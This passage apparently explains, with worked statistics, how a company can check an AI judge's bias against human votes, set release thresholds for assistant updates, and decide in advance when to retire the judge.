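For each of the 12 updates, the company subtracts the live lead from the judge's lead. Suppose these differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 18 points. Each live lead has a standard error of 10 points, so if the judge's own noise is negligible, the judge's bias has a standard deviation of about √(18² − 10²), or 15 points. This estimate is rough because there are only 12 updates, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 29 points.

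If 15 points is right and errors follow a bell curve, the company can be 95% sure that the judge's estimate of a lead is no more than 25 points too high, and equally sure that it is no more than 25 points too low. It can therefore release an update that leads by more than 45 points with the judge, reject one that trails by more than 5, and ask people to vote on anything in between. This assumes large and small improvements are equally likely. If most updates change little, a 45-point lead is more likely to be an error, and the company should require a larger lead before releasing an update without a vote.

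Next, the company checks whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose four of the 12 updates used a base model from another supplier, and the judge overrated these by 20 points on average while underrating the other eight by 10. The difference between the two families explains nearly all of the judge's bias, so correcting each family separately would leave little error beyond the noise in the votes. The company should confirm this on later updates, because trying enough ways to group 12 results will turn up a pattern by chance.

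The company should also compare the judge's win rate with the voters' within each topic, such as flight bookings or travel advice. With 200 votes per topic and a judge that is right 74% of the time, the measured gap between the two rates has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the company checks five topics, it should ignore gaps smaller than about 9 points.

When an update needs a live test, the company can use the smallest gap that matters to calculate how many votes it needs. With human votes alone, it would need about 2,370 decisive votes for an 80% chance of showing that an update with a true 20-point lead is better. Using the votes to correct the judge's score reduces this to about 1,820. If 44% of votes are ties, as in Arena's comparisons between versions of one model, the company would have to collect about 3,250 votes to get 1,820 decisive ones. The prompts should be a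 random sample of what the assistant's users ask, and each person should vote only once.

Before using the judge, the company should also write down which results would make it retire the judge. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain them away. Suppose the company collects 500 decisive votes on random prompts every month and retires the judge if the judge predicts fewer than 70% of them. A judge whose true accuracy is still 74% would fail by chance in about 2% of months, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 66% would fail in about 97%.

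The judge's accuracy can stay the same while more of its errors favor one side, so the company needs a separate rule for bias. If all the votes in a quarter compare the current version with the previous one, 1,500 votes give an estimate of the judge's error in the gap between the two versions, with a standard error of about 9 points. An error of more than 20 points would be a good reason to retire the judge.

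The company should stop using the judge immediately, whatever the latest votes show, if the provider replaces the judge's underlying model or the company starts training the assistant on the judge's scores. After either change, the judge's record no longer applies.

The company can then repeat the check with a new judge. Gan and colleagues say that developers can reuse existing human ratings when they change the benchmark's tasks, and need new ratings only for substantially different kinds of model. But Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena that people's standards rise as models improve, so even ratings of unchanged models can become outdated.
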